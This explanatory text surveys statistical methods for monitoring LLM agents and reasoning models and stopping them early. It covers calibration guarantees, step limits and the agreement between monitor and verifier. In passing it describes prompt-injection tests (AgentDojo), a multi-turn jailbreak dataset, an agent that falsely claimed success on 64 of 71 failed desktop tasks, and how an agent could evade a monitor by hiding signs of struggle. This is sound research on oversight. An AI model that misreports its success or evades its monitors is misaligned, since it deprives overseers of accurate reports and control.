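If any score can provide a valid guarantee, a monitor may not need a likelihood ratio. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test this simpler approach. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold λ, with no classifiers to train. They choose λ by conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The threshold is the largest λ for which

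[n/(n + 1)] × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Here, n is the number of safe or correct calibration sequences, R(λ) is the share of them on which the monitor would have raised an alarm, and ε is the permitted false alarm rate. The extra 1/(n + 1) counts the next sequence as a false alarm. With 199 safe sequences and ε = 5%, the monitor may raise an alarm on up to nine of them, because nine plus the next one makes 10 out of 200.

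Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps the average loss at or below ε for any bounded loss that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. False alarms satisfy this condition because lowering λ can only remove alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show the method is the same as the rank rule for a yes/no loss such as a false alarm. Schirmer's monitor therefore also calibrates on one number from each run, its lowest score.

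Requiring the loss to be monotone in λ rules out some losses that a deployer might prefer to control. For example, the combined loss from false alarms and wasted steps can fall and then rise again as λ changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

Conformal risk control guarantees its limit on risk only on average over calibration sets. In one of its original tests, on outlining growths in medical images, the target was to miss at most 10% of the relevant pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the measured rate probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version whose guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets, as does the guarantee for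 *E-valuator*'s calibrated threshold.

They compared both versions of their monitor with both versions of *E-valuator* on MATH, where Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. All the monitors received the same verifier scores and calibration sets. The stricter single threshold and the calibrated version of *E-valuator* had about the same power. The 1/α version had the highest power at low false alarm limits, but on Mistral it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits, which is another case of an estimated ratio failing.

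The single threshold raised its correct alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than *E-valuator* did. It was also earlier on two sets of harmful outputs. In the first, people tried over several turns to get a model to misbehave, and no monitor caught more than 80% of the harmful conversations. In the second, FineHarm, the verifier had been trained on similar data to judge harm token by token, and power was close to 100%.

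Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier on MATH with the lowest probability that Mistral gave to any token in each step, which requires no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, power fell from over 90% to about 50%. This drop is much larger than the differences in power between the stopping methods.

To limit misses instead, users can apply the same formula to failing sequences and choose the smallest λ that satisfies it. *E-valuator* has no such option. But a single threshold can guarantee a limit on only one of the two error rates, and Schirmer and colleagues found that strict limits on misses caused many false alarms.

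### Which method detects failures sooner?

*E-valuator* reached the opposite conclusion about speed. One of its comparison methods, the PAC verifier, is almost the same as Schirmer's stricter monitor because both use a single threshold on the raw scores with a high-probability guarantee. *E-valuator* used fewer steps on failing runs than the PAC verifier on every dataset except AIME. On HotpotQA, with α at 40%, it averaged 3.2 steps, compared with 4.3 for the PAC verifier.

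Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the papers measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues average it only over failures the monitor catches. *E-valuator* reports the average length of failing runs under each monitor, and this average appears to include runs the monitor never stops.

Suppose there are 100 failing runs of 10 steps each. Monitor A stops 50 of them at step 3 and misses the rest. Monitor B stops the same 50 at step 3 and another 30 at step 9.

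| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs caught | 50% | 80% |
| Average step of a correct alarm | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Average steps used, counting misses as 10 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Monitor B is never slower than A on any run, but its average alarm comes later because it also catches difficult cases that A misses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) similarly warns that a detector that raises very few alarms can have a short detection time without being useful.

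This can't explain all of Schirmer's results. On FineHarm, the single threshold caught more harmful outputs than *E-valuator* and also caught them earlier. FineHarm has a score for every token, so *E-valuator* had to train a classifier for each position in the text. Noisy estimates at late positions, where there is less data, would raise the maxima of safe sequences and therefore the threshold at every position. The higher threshold would delay alarms, but neither paper tests this explanation.

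The verifier's quality may also matter. Combining several scores should help most when each one is unreliable, as in *E-valuator*'s experiments. When a single low score is strong evidence of failure, a simple threshold works nearly as well. A deployer can compare the two methods for a particular agent by running both on the same recorded runs and measuring the total steps each saves at the same false alarm rate.

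### Moving a threshold to new tasks

Randomly splitting one dataset makes the calibration and test runs exchangeable, but in deployment, new tasks may differ from the old ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested this with monitors that read a model's internal activations. Two of the tests used single requests. In one, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes inputs, and in the other it had to predict whether the model would refuse.

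The other two tests involved agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. The monitor read the agent's activations just after such a result and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. On ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents on business websites, the monitor predicted whether the agent would fail the task.

Gao chose each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false alarm rate would be at most 10%. This takes at least 29 independent healthy cases, or 59 for a limit of 5%.

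| Test | Healthy calibration cases | False alarm rate on test cases | Target cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 2.0% | 65% |
| Future refusals | 372 | 8.7% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 18.7% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no valid threshold | none |

On AgentDojo, two other monitors, one using only the visible record and one combining it with the activations, each had a false alarm rate of 20.0%. The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark but involved different user tasks. If they had been independent cases from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms among the 75 healthy test cases would have been 0.17%. But cases that share a user task probably resemble each other, so 100 calibration cases may contain less information than 100 independent ones. That would make the result less surprising and the original guarantee too optimistic.

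The definition of a case also mattered. Each AgentDojo case combined ten attempts at one task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. When Gao repeated the analysis with one, three or five attempts per case and new thresholds, the false alarm rates were between 9% and 13%. Gao made these comparisons after the main result was known, but they show that a threshold set for single attempts wouldn't suit an agent that retries.

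At the 5% setting, the AgentDojo monitors had few false alarms but detected at most two of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instruction. One monitor detected none, despite an AUC of 0.92 for individual attempts. This can happen because AUC measures how well a monitor ranks cases overall, while the alarm threshold needed to keep false alarms low depends only on the few healthy cases with the most alarming scores.

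Some scores transfer better to new tasks. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories (2026)*, a study of robot monitors, successful runs had similar scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A deployer can make the same comparison before relying on an old threshold, because it requires only successful runs of the new tasks.

Using the monitor also changes the data available for later calibration. Once it stops a run, nobody learns whether that run would have succeeded. The successes that remain all have maxima below the old threshold, so recalibrating on them lowers the threshold and stops more runs that would have succeeded. Each further recalibration makes the problem worse. The deployer could avoid this by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue, if continuing is safe.

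Even when new runs resemble the old ones, the guarantee holds only on average across easy and hard tasks. In Gao's AgentDojo test at the 5% setting, the monitor using only the visible record had two false alarms, both among the 14 healthy cases set in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The false alarm rate was therefore 14% in Slack and 2.7% overall. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but the average guarantee would allow false alarms to be concentrated in one kind of task. Calibrating each kind of task separately would prevent this but require more data. With five kinds of task and *E-valuator*'s default settings, the thresholds alone would require at least 580 successful runs.

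## Experiments with the behaviour of coding and computer-use agents

A verifier has to score every step, but the harness already logs other evidence: failed tool calls, repeated commands, how much the agent has written and how long it has been running. Two studies from 2026 build sequential tests on these logs. LeBet, which monitors a coding agent, caught 30% of failing runs, and CURA, which monitors an agent that operates a desktop computer, caught 42%. Failing runs also tend to be long, so both methods have to be compared with a simple limit on the number of steps.

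### LeBet: betting on learned rules

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,678 yes-or-no conditions on the record of the run so far, such as "at least two tool calls failed in the first 20 steps". A language model proposed the basic types of condition, and the researchers varied the numbers in them and added the opposite of each. A search program then combines conditions into at most eight rules. The monitor fires on a step if every condition in at least one rule holds. The search looks for rules that fire much more often in failing runs than in successful ones.

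The monitor then bets on how often the rules fire. If X_s is 1 when they fire at step s and 0 when they don't, the evidence after t steps is

E_t = the product, over steps s = 1 to t, of exp(λX_s)/(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(λ)).

Here p₀ is a reference firing rate and λ sets the size of the bet. The evidence is the wealth from the flag example in another notation, with a far higher base rate. In the experiment, p₀ was 0.78 and λ was 0.328. A step on which the rules fired multiplied the evidence by 1.065, and a quiet step multiplied it by 0.768, so one quiet step cancelled about four firing ones. Between steps 50 and 500 only, the monitor stopped a run if the evidence reached 100, which corresponds to α = 1%.

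Suppose that in all but a share ε₀ of healthy runs, the running average of the probability of firing, given the record at each step, stays at or below p₀ throughout the monitored window. The false alarm rate is then at most α + ε₀. Unlike in the flag example, a healthy run can go through a difficult stretch as long as its running average doesn't exceed p₀.

Since nobody knows these probabilities, LeBet estimates them from past runs, and this takes two assumptions:

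- **Exchangeability.** Within each class, successful or failing, new runs must be exchangeable with past ones.
- **Stability.** Removing or exchanging a few of the past runs must not greatly change how often the learned rules fire on most other runs.

LeBet needs the second assumption because it learns the rules and sets p₀ on the same runs. This avoids splitting a small dataset, but rules that overfit those runs would make healthy behaviour look quieter than it is. Chen and colleagues assume stability rather than measure it. A computer has checked their proofs, so any doubt about the guarantee concerns the assumptions.

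### Results on SWE-bench Lite

The agent used the small open model Ministral 3 8B on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects. Chen and colleagues used 180 runs for learning and 120 for testing.

| | Learning runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 46 of 146 | 29 of 98 (29.6%) |
| Successful runs stopped | 1 of 34 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Tokens saved | 38.80% | 34.46% |

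Among the test runs that the monitor let finish, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without it.

The false alarm rate is very uncertain because there were only 22 successful test runs. Three of them had false alarms, which gives an exact 95% interval of 2.9% to 34.9%. The researchers had set ε₀ to 10%, so the limit for known firing rates was 11%. The result is compatible with that limit, since a true rate of 11% would produce three or more false alarms 44% of the time. It isn't compatible with 1%, the part of the budget allotted to the bet, because three false alarms would then occur only about 0.1% of the time. Even no false alarms in 22 runs would have left rates of up to 15% plausible.

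With 34 successful learning runs, the theorem's limit for learned rules is also looser than 11%. It is at least 27% at 95% confidence, even if the rules are perfectly stable, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the theory.

The evidence that LeBet can tell successful runs from failing ones is also fairly weak. If 32 alarms were assigned at random to the 120 test runs, there would be about a 10% chance that three or fewer fell on successful runs. The token saving looks better, since skipping 34% of tasks at random would lose about seven of the 22 successes and LeBet lost three. But the saving is large partly because the runs LeBet stops are long.

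### How close LeBet comes to a step limit

The evidence cannot reach 100 before step 73, even if the rules fire on every step. A fixed limit of 73 steps would therefore have stopped every run that LeBet stopped, at the same step or earlier, and saved at least as many tokens.

Most of the alarms came at step 73, the earliest step at which an alarm was possible. Chen and colleagues describe one stopped failure and one stopped success, each chosen because its stopping time was closest to the median for its group, and both stopped at step 73. At least 15 of the 29 failures and two of the three successes must therefore have stopped at that step. In these runs, the rules had fired on every step from the first.

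The rules are readable, which makes it possible to see how this happens. Some describe obvious trouble, such as eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. Others fire when something is absent:

- One fires until the agent has made three edits, with a delay of eight steps.
- One fires if the agent repeated itself at most once in its first 50 steps and has had fewer than 32 repeated failed actions so far.
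- One looks for tool errors in an earlier window of five steps, but because of how it treats missing data, it also fires on the first 12 steps of every run.

The evidence therefore doubles during the first 12 steps of every run, whatever the agent does. The failed run and the successful run that were stopped had identical evidence at every step. In the failed run, the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file, while in the successful run it had correctly changed a default file permission.

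Unlike a 73-step limit, LeBet lets some long runs continue. In one of these, the agent fixed a bug with empty arrays and finished successfully after 122 steps. A fair comparison would set the step limit so that it ended three successful runs, as LeBet did, and then count the failures each method caught. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the learned rules improve on a step limit.

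### CURA and an agent that never admitted failure

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs. One part of the agent checks whether a task is possible, another writes a plan, and a third carries it out in at most 100 steps. All three use the model qwen3.7-plus. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71.

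The simplest monitor, which would ask the agent whether it had succeeded, would have missed 64 of the 71 failures, because the agent ended those runs by claiming success. Of the other seven, six ran out of steps and a content filter ended one. The executor had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Its claims also became less reliable as runs grew longer, with 88% correct when made within ten steps but 41% after more than 50.

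The prompt probably explains part of this. It told the executor to reserve the failure tool for unrecoverable errors and not to question the earlier check of whether the task was possible. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks, and in four of them the executor wrote that the task was impossible but then deferred to the check. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent that Kumar and colleagues ran on the same tasks, reported failure 142 times, although more than half of its success claims were false.

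Despite its claims, the agent often wrote comments such as "I've been going in circles" while working. CURA uses these comments as one of six signals:

- how often phrases of this kind occurred in the last ten steps
- how unusual the step was in its duration, screen change and amount of writing, compared with successful runs
- how far the new screen differed from a prediction based on successful runs
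- the number of output tokens
- how widely the agent's visits were spread over different screens
- how few new screens it was seeing.

At each step, CURA standardises the signals and adds them up, with signs fixed in advance so that a higher total S_t means more risk. It then feeds the total into a CUSUM:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5).

Because S_t isn't a likelihood ratio, the threshold has to come from past runs.

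### Setting the threshold from successful runs

CURA sets its threshold with Learn-then-Test, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues that treats the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. The user lists candidate thresholds from highest to lowest. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its false alarm rate exceeds α. The method starts with the highest threshold, which gives the fewest false alarms, and works down the list until it fails to reject a null hypothesis. It then uses the last threshold for which it rejected the null hypothesis.

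Each test is an exact binomial calculation. With 290 successful runs and α = 10%, a threshold passes if at most 20 of those runs set off an alarm. If the true alarm rate were above 10%, the probability of 20 or fewer alarms would be below 5%. The probability of 21 or fewer could be above 5%, so a threshold that produces 21 alarms fails.

Testing many thresholds would normally inflate the error, just as checking a run many times does, but the fixed order prevents this without further correction. To choose any unsafe threshold, the method must mistakenly pass the first one on the list whose actual false alarm rate is above α, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

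For a single alarm threshold, the result is essentially the same as the high-probability rule in *E-valuator*. Learn-then-Test is more general than conformal risk control because its fixed-order argument still works if the error rate rises and falls along the list. CURA's guarantee covers only false alarms, so the threshold can be set without any failing runs, which helps when an agent rarely fails.

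| α | False alarm rate | Failing runs caught | Median steps from alarm to end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The false alarm rates in the table come from the same successful runs that set the thresholds, so Kumar and colleagues also split the successes at random 200 times into fitting, calibration and test sets. At α = 10%, the false alarm rate on test runs averaged 5.6% and exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, while the detection rate averaged 41%. This is good evidence that the calibration works when new runs resemble old ones. The 42.3% detection rate is less precise because it is based on 30 of 71 failures, which gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 55%.

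A supplement to the study describes an anytime-valid version. It replaces the CUSUM with a bet on conformal p-values, which measure how unusual a step is compared with steps from successful runs. At α = 10%, its false alarm rate was 9.7%. It raised alarms earlier than the CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

However, comparing a step with a pool of past steps doesn't guarantee a fair bet, because unusual steps probably come in clusters. This clustering may be inflating the evidence, since the observed rate is surprisingly close to its limit for a betting test on short runs.

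### Run length as a rival explanation

Failed runs in the OSWorld experiment were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones. The median success took only 10 steps, so most successful runs ended before a CUSUM could accumulate much evidence. This alone can give a monitor a low false alarm rate.

On complete runs, the total number of output tokens predicted failure with an AUC of 0.802. Combining eight signals raised the AUC to 0.828, but the difference could be due to chance. A combination of 12 signals that excluded token totals and step counts reached 0.808, so length isn't the only useful information.

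The comparison during a run is more relevant to deciding when to stop. Kumar and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to calibrate two simpler alarms, a CUSUM on token counts alone and a step limit. At each α, the false alarm rates of all three methods were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

| α | CURA | Token count | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.2% | 26.8% | 18.3% (74 steps) |
| 10% | 42.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% (40 steps) |
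| 20% | 60.6% | 38.0% | 46.5% (26 steps) |

At α = 10%, CURA caught 30 failures and a 40-step limit caught 24. This gap could easily be due to chance unless CURA also caught nearly every failure that the limit did. The gap of ten failures at α = 20% is less likely to be due to chance. At either setting, a step limit caught about 80% as many failures as CURA without using screenshots, phrases or predictions.

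The step limit does well because long runs are more likely to fail. In this experiment, 24 failing and 20 successful runs reached the 40-step limit, so reaching it raised the probability of failure from 20% to 55%. An alarm from CURA at α = 10% raised it to 61%. A calibrated step limit is also a sequential test, with the same guarantee as CURA's threshold.

Coding agents tend to take more steps when they fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Failing runs took 22 more steps than successful ones for SWE-agent, 44 more for OpenHands and 74 more for Prometheus. In *AgentStop* (2026), an agent with an 18.8% success rate on the same benchmark had no successes after step 60. A 60-step limit would have saved the energy used after that point without losing any successes, so the study excluded that energy from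 the savings it reported for its monitor.

A limit also ends the most expensive runs. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, point out that an agent's token count grows quadratically with the number of turns. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost. "Tokens saved" is therefore a weak measure of a monitor's skill, since any rule that ends long runs will save many tokens.

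In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) simulated giving each task to a small model first and passing it to a large one after a timeout or a failed attempt. This cut computing costs by 16.4% without lowering the success rate. Sorting the tasks by their true difficulty would have cut them by 17.9%. The result provides little evidence about whether time limits help, because the best timeout was two hours, which was already the maximum length of a run, and stopping the small model earlier reduced the saving. The simulation also used the benchmark's own tests to recognise failed attempts, and a deployer wouldn't have those tests.

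### Where behaviour could add more

A step limit must be set late enough for most successful runs to finish, and many runs fail long before that. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted the agent from different points in 47 coding runs to estimate when each run lost its chance of success. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, and the median run was 75 steps long, so the typical failure was settled around step 20, long before LeBet can raise an alarm. In 40 of the 47 runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared at some point after the first edit.

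Signs that an agent will fail are hard to recognise early. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested how well an agent's uncertainty predicted failure on long research tasks. The agent's stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but no uncertainty signal exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often switched lines of search, so their early uncertainty was a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be wrong.

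A monitor's predictions may also mainly reflect how hard the task is. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tries to prevent this by training the monitor on pairs of partial runs, one successful and one failing, from the same task and at the same stage of progress. Task difficulty and run length therefore can't help the monitor tell the two apart in training. The method also restarts the runs it stops. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that it reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%.

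This distinction matters if the agent starts again after the alarm. A task that is too hard will probably fail again, so the monitor needs to find runs that went wrong on tasks the agent can solve. If the operator gives up on the task instead, recognising a hard task early is just as useful as noticing a mistake.

### Ending the run or calling for help

Because the agent usually succeeds, ending every run at CURA's alarm can substantially reduce the share of tasks solved. With a threshold chosen to give 10% false alarms, stopping saved 28.3% of output tokens but lowered that share from 80.3% to 72.3%. With a threshold chosen to give 2%, it saved 17.7% of tokens and lowered the share by only 1.6 percentage points. The stricter setting gives most of the saving with a fifth of the loss, probably because it stops only the longest runs.

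Kumar and colleagues also used the alarm to call a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, instead of ending the run. Opus read the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, then gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again, at most twice per task. They reran 70 of the failed tasks this way. Opus was called in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 succeeded.

Having Opus write the plan for every rerun from the start also solved 23 tasks, but the alarm involved Opus in only about half as many runs. Seventeen tasks succeeded under both approaches, and another six succeeded only with the alarm.

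The experiment doesn't show that the alarm went off at good moments to intervene, because Opus gave a different kind of help in each approach and Kumar and colleagues didn't test interventions at random moments. Some tasks would also have succeeded on a second attempt without help. The researchers say that 13 of the changed outcomes under each approach are consistent with ordinary variation between runs.

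In deployment, the alarm would also interrupt runs that were going well. At the threshold for α = 20%, it flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs. When the researchers reran those 46 with Opus on call, 38 succeeded again and eight failed. Adding the 23 recovered tasks to the original 290 and subtracting those eight gives 305 solved tasks out of 361, or 84.5%.

This estimate is probably too high because all but one of the failed tasks got a second attempt, while the 244 successes without an alarm kept their original results. Rerunning those successes would probably have turned some into failures, since two of the eight losses occurred in reruns where Opus never intervened.

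### What one agent and one benchmark can show

Each main experiment used one agent and one benchmark, which is enough to test whether a calibration method keeps false alarms within its limit when new runs resemble old ones. CURA passed this test. These experiments don't show whether the same signals, threshold or savings would carry over to another agent.

CURA's threshold became unreliable when just one component changed. The false alarm rate tripled after Opus replaced the original planner. The signals still predicted failure, but with an AUC of only 0.717.

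Kumar and colleagues refitted the whole monitor on UI-TARS, the weaker agent. Run length alone had an AUC of 0.784, and adding the other signals lowered it to 0.768. UI-TARS fails by getting stuck in loops, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit. When the stronger agent fails, it usually stops by itself and wrongly reports success, so repeated actions are a much weaker sign of failure.

Detection also varied by type of task. At α = 10%, CURA caught 61% of the 28 failures on tasks that involved several programs, 22% of the nine in the web browser, and none of the five in the word processor and media player. The failures it missed were mostly short runs with no sign of trouble. In one document task, the agent carried out a mistaken plan perfectly, so the run showed none of the struggling that the monitor detects.

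An agent trying to avoid detection could appear to be doing well by keeping its runs short and leaving out phrases that signal trouble. Kumar and colleagues did not test such an agent. They advise against ever training an agent against its monitor, because this could teach it to hide its failures.

The same model can behave differently in another harness. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested a rule that ends a coding run after its tests have passed twice. With the model Qwen3.6-27B in the harness SWE-agent, the rule saved 54.2% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, which exceeded the study's preset limit. In a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, the same model took about half as many steps and did much less work after its tests first passed. Some of the extra work in SWE-agent was useful, as it fixed 24 incorrect patches and broke only three correct ones.

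## Experiments on stopping once an answer has settled

The rule that ended coding runs after their tests had passed twice was meant to save work on finished tasks rather than to catch failures. Most experiments on saving work this way use reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models often reach their final answer early and then generate thousands of tokens rechecking it. A stopping rule can save those tokens, but if it stops the model too soon, the user gets a wrong answer that more reasoning would have corrected.

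The null hypothesis is now that the answer hasn't settled, so more work could still improve it. A false alarm means stopping a run whose answer would have changed from wrong to right, and a miss means letting a run continue after its answer has settled.

An agent that misses a chance to stop usually just wastes computation, but sometimes it ends up with a worse answer. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) examined an agent that searches for information before it answers a question. The agent could already have answered correctly before 27% of its searches. On 60 of the 200 questions, the extra searching only wasted computation, but on ten it led the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

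Giving up on a question that looks too hard is a separate decision from stopping once an answer has settled. The null hypothesis is that the run would reach the right answer if it continued, so a false alarm means abandoning a question the model could have solved.

### CES: betting that the answer has settled

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) tests both decisions at once with a method called CES. At each blank line in the reasoning, the monitor makes the model state an answer and then lets it continue. Each chunk of text between blank lines counts as one step. The main signal is stability, the number of consecutive chunks with the same answer, divided by 8 and capped at 1. The monitor smooths this signal by weighting each new value 0.3 and the previous smoothed value 0.7.

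Two e-processes then bet on the smoothed signal s_t:

- The commit bet pays φ_t = s_t − e_t, where e_t = 0.05s_t + 0.95e_{t−1} is a much slower average of the same signal.
- The give-up bet pays φ_t = 1 if the signal has fallen since the last chunk, −1 if it has risen and 0 if it hasn't changed.

Each e-process starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ_tφ_t at every chunk. The stake λ_t lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier chunks. The model returns its current answer if the commit wealth reaches 1/α first, and abandons the question if the give-up wealth does. The null hypothesis for each bet is that φ_t averages at most zero, given everything so far. Ville's inequality then keeps the false alarm rate at or below α without a calibration set.

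Lee and colleagues tested CES with three open models on four mathematics benchmarks. They compared it mainly with Conformal Thinking, which sets its thresholds from past runs, in this case 50 for each combination of model and benchmark.

| Accuracy, averaged over 12 combinations | Commit or give up | Commit only |
|---|---|---|
| CES with the stability signal, at half the tokens | 0.574 | 0.567 |
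| Best version of Conformal Thinking, at half the tokens | 0.441 | 0.545 |
| Full reasoning | 0.726 | 0.726 |

Most of CES's advantage in the first column comes from the rule for giving up, since CES led by just 0.022 when both methods could only commit. The version of Conformal Thinking that scored 0.441 never got above 0.445 with both rules active, even with the full token budget, so it probably gave up on many questions the model could solve. Halving the tokens also reduced CES's correct answers by about a fifth.

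Making the model state its answer so often added 43% to 83% to the computation over a complete run. When Lee and colleagues compared methods by total computation, CES reached an accuracy of 0.478 at half the full computation, while cutting every run off at a fixed point reached 0.435. They report that counting tokens instead would change such results by only 0.01 to 0.02, which is too little to explain the gap between 0.478 and the 0.574 in the table. The 0.574 therefore probably leaves out the extra answers, although the paper describes its token counts as including them.

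CES needs the model to produce a short answer at any point, so that the monitor can compare it with the previous one. CES worked on a benchmark of predicting what a Python function returns, but a coding agent halfway through a large change has no such answer.

### What the CES guarantee covers

The guarantee limits how often the monitor stops when the signal has no tendency to rise, but not how often the answer is wrong. A model that repeats a wrong answer produces the same rising signal as one that repeats a right answer. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step when a user needs a limit on wrong answers.

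They also measured how often committing early lost an answer that the full run would have got right. At α = 10%, this happened in 25.6% of all runs, or 36.3% of those that would have ended correctly. At α = 1%, the figures were 13.5% and 19.2%. The 25.6% figure ranged from 16% to 41% between combinations of model and benchmark. A deployer can use the same α throughout without recalibrating, but the risk of losing a correct answer will vary with the model and task.

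Even the guarantee about the signal is doubtful, because smoothing makes successive values strongly correlated. Suppose the answer has changed at every chunk so far, so the smoothed signal and its slow average are both at 0.125. The model then gives the same answer eight times in a row, which raises the smoothed signal to 0.73 but the slow average to only 0.22. If the model then resumes changing its answer at every chunk, the smoothed signal falls so gradually that the next four commit bets still win, whereas the first of them would lose without the smoothing.

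The null hypothesis has to hold after every possible record, so a run violates it if the model might repeat an answer eight times after such a start. Nearly all real runs probably violate it.

In practice, the commit rule behaves much like a counter of repeated answers. If the model gives the same answer from the first chunk on, and both averages start at 0.125, wealth passes 10 (the alarm threshold for α = 10%) at the 15th identical answer and 100 (the threshold for α = 1%) at the 27th. The alarms come at the same point whether the answer is right or wrong.

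Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a slowly drifting signal can violate the null hypothesis, and they prove a weaker limit for this case. The limit is α × c, where c is an upper limit on the average final wealth and could be 1 if the null hypothesis held. Their measured values for the commit bet ranged from 158 to 1,118, which put the weaker limit above 100% even at α = 1%, so it rules nothing out. The give-up bet came closer to meeting its assumption, with values below 1 in eight of the 12 combinations.

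### Conformal Thinking

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) controls wrong answers directly, using past questions with known answers. Its monitor also checks the model at the end of each chunk and can use any confidence signal. It commits to an answer when the signal rises above an upper threshold and gives up when the signal falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises during the run along an S-shaped curve, so the model must become more confident to continue.

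In this setting, a false positive is a commitment to a wrong answer, even if the full run would also have ended with a wrong answer. When the monitor gives up on a run, the false negative loss is the share of the remaining steps at which the model's answer would have been right. The user sets a limit on each. The method estimates the loss at each possible threshold from the calibration set and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the threshold that wastes the fewest steps among those whose loss, including the margin, stays within the limit.

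Like the other methods that calibrate on whole runs, this one allows dependent steps but requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. It also assumes, as conformal risk control does, that the risk changes in only one direction as a threshold moves. This assumption can fail. If a model has the right answer at 80% confidence but later switches to a wrong one at 95%, raising the threshold from 75% to 90% makes it stop on the wrong answer.

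Wang and colleagues tested the method on past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They calibrated it on 50 problems and repeated the random split 40 times. The measured risk stayed below its target with the margin but exceeded it in many splits without the margin, especially for the rule on giving up. The risk also stayed below target when they calibrated on mathematics and tested on science questions. Calibrating on short chains of thought and testing on long ones caused problems for the lower threshold, whose shape depends on the length of the reasoning.

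The two thresholds save tokens on different questions. The upper threshold provided most of the saving when three-quarters of the questions were solvable. When many were unsolvable, it saved little because the model's confidence never reached it, and the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

Lee and colleagues describe the margin as based on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 15 percentage points for 50 runs at 90% confidence. With a margin that large, no threshold could meet a 10% target, even if it made no mistakes in calibration. This fits their finding that calibration was often impossible at strict targets. The exact calculation behind Gao's thresholds needs only 29 runs without an error to confirm a 10% limit, so part of the disadvantage Lee and colleagues found may come from the Hoeffding margin rather than from calibration itself.

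### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning models often work at length on questions that can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes "the question is well posed" as the null hypothesis. A false alarm therefore means refusing a question that has an answer, and power is the share of unanswerable questions on which the monitor stops the model.

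Xie and colleagues compared reasoning on answerable and unanswerable school mathematics problems and collected 102 phrases that signal missing information, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, the monitor counts how many of these phrases have appeared in the model's reasoning and uses the count as evidence.

Their first rule treats the phrases as a renewal process, a series of events separated by independent random gaps. If the gaps in well-posed runs have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and N_t phrases have appeared by token t, the test statistic is

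Z_t = (N_t − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

For a well-posed question, Z approaches a standard normal distribution as t grows. With k checks, the rule uses a significance level of 1 − (1 − α)^{1/k} at each. For 20 checks and α = 5%, this level is 0.26%, which requires a Z of 2.80. If the gaps between phrases have a mean and standard deviation of 500 tokens, a well-posed run averages four phrases by token 2,000, and the monitor stops a run that has produced ten or more by then.

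The correction assumes independent checks, but each check recounts all the earlier phrases. This overlap usually makes the correction too strict, which is safe. Two other approximations could make it too lenient. Phrases of doubt probably come in clusters, and Xie and colleagues base the number of checks on the median length of past runs, so about half the runs can have more checks than the correction allows for. They describe the theory as a practical approximation.

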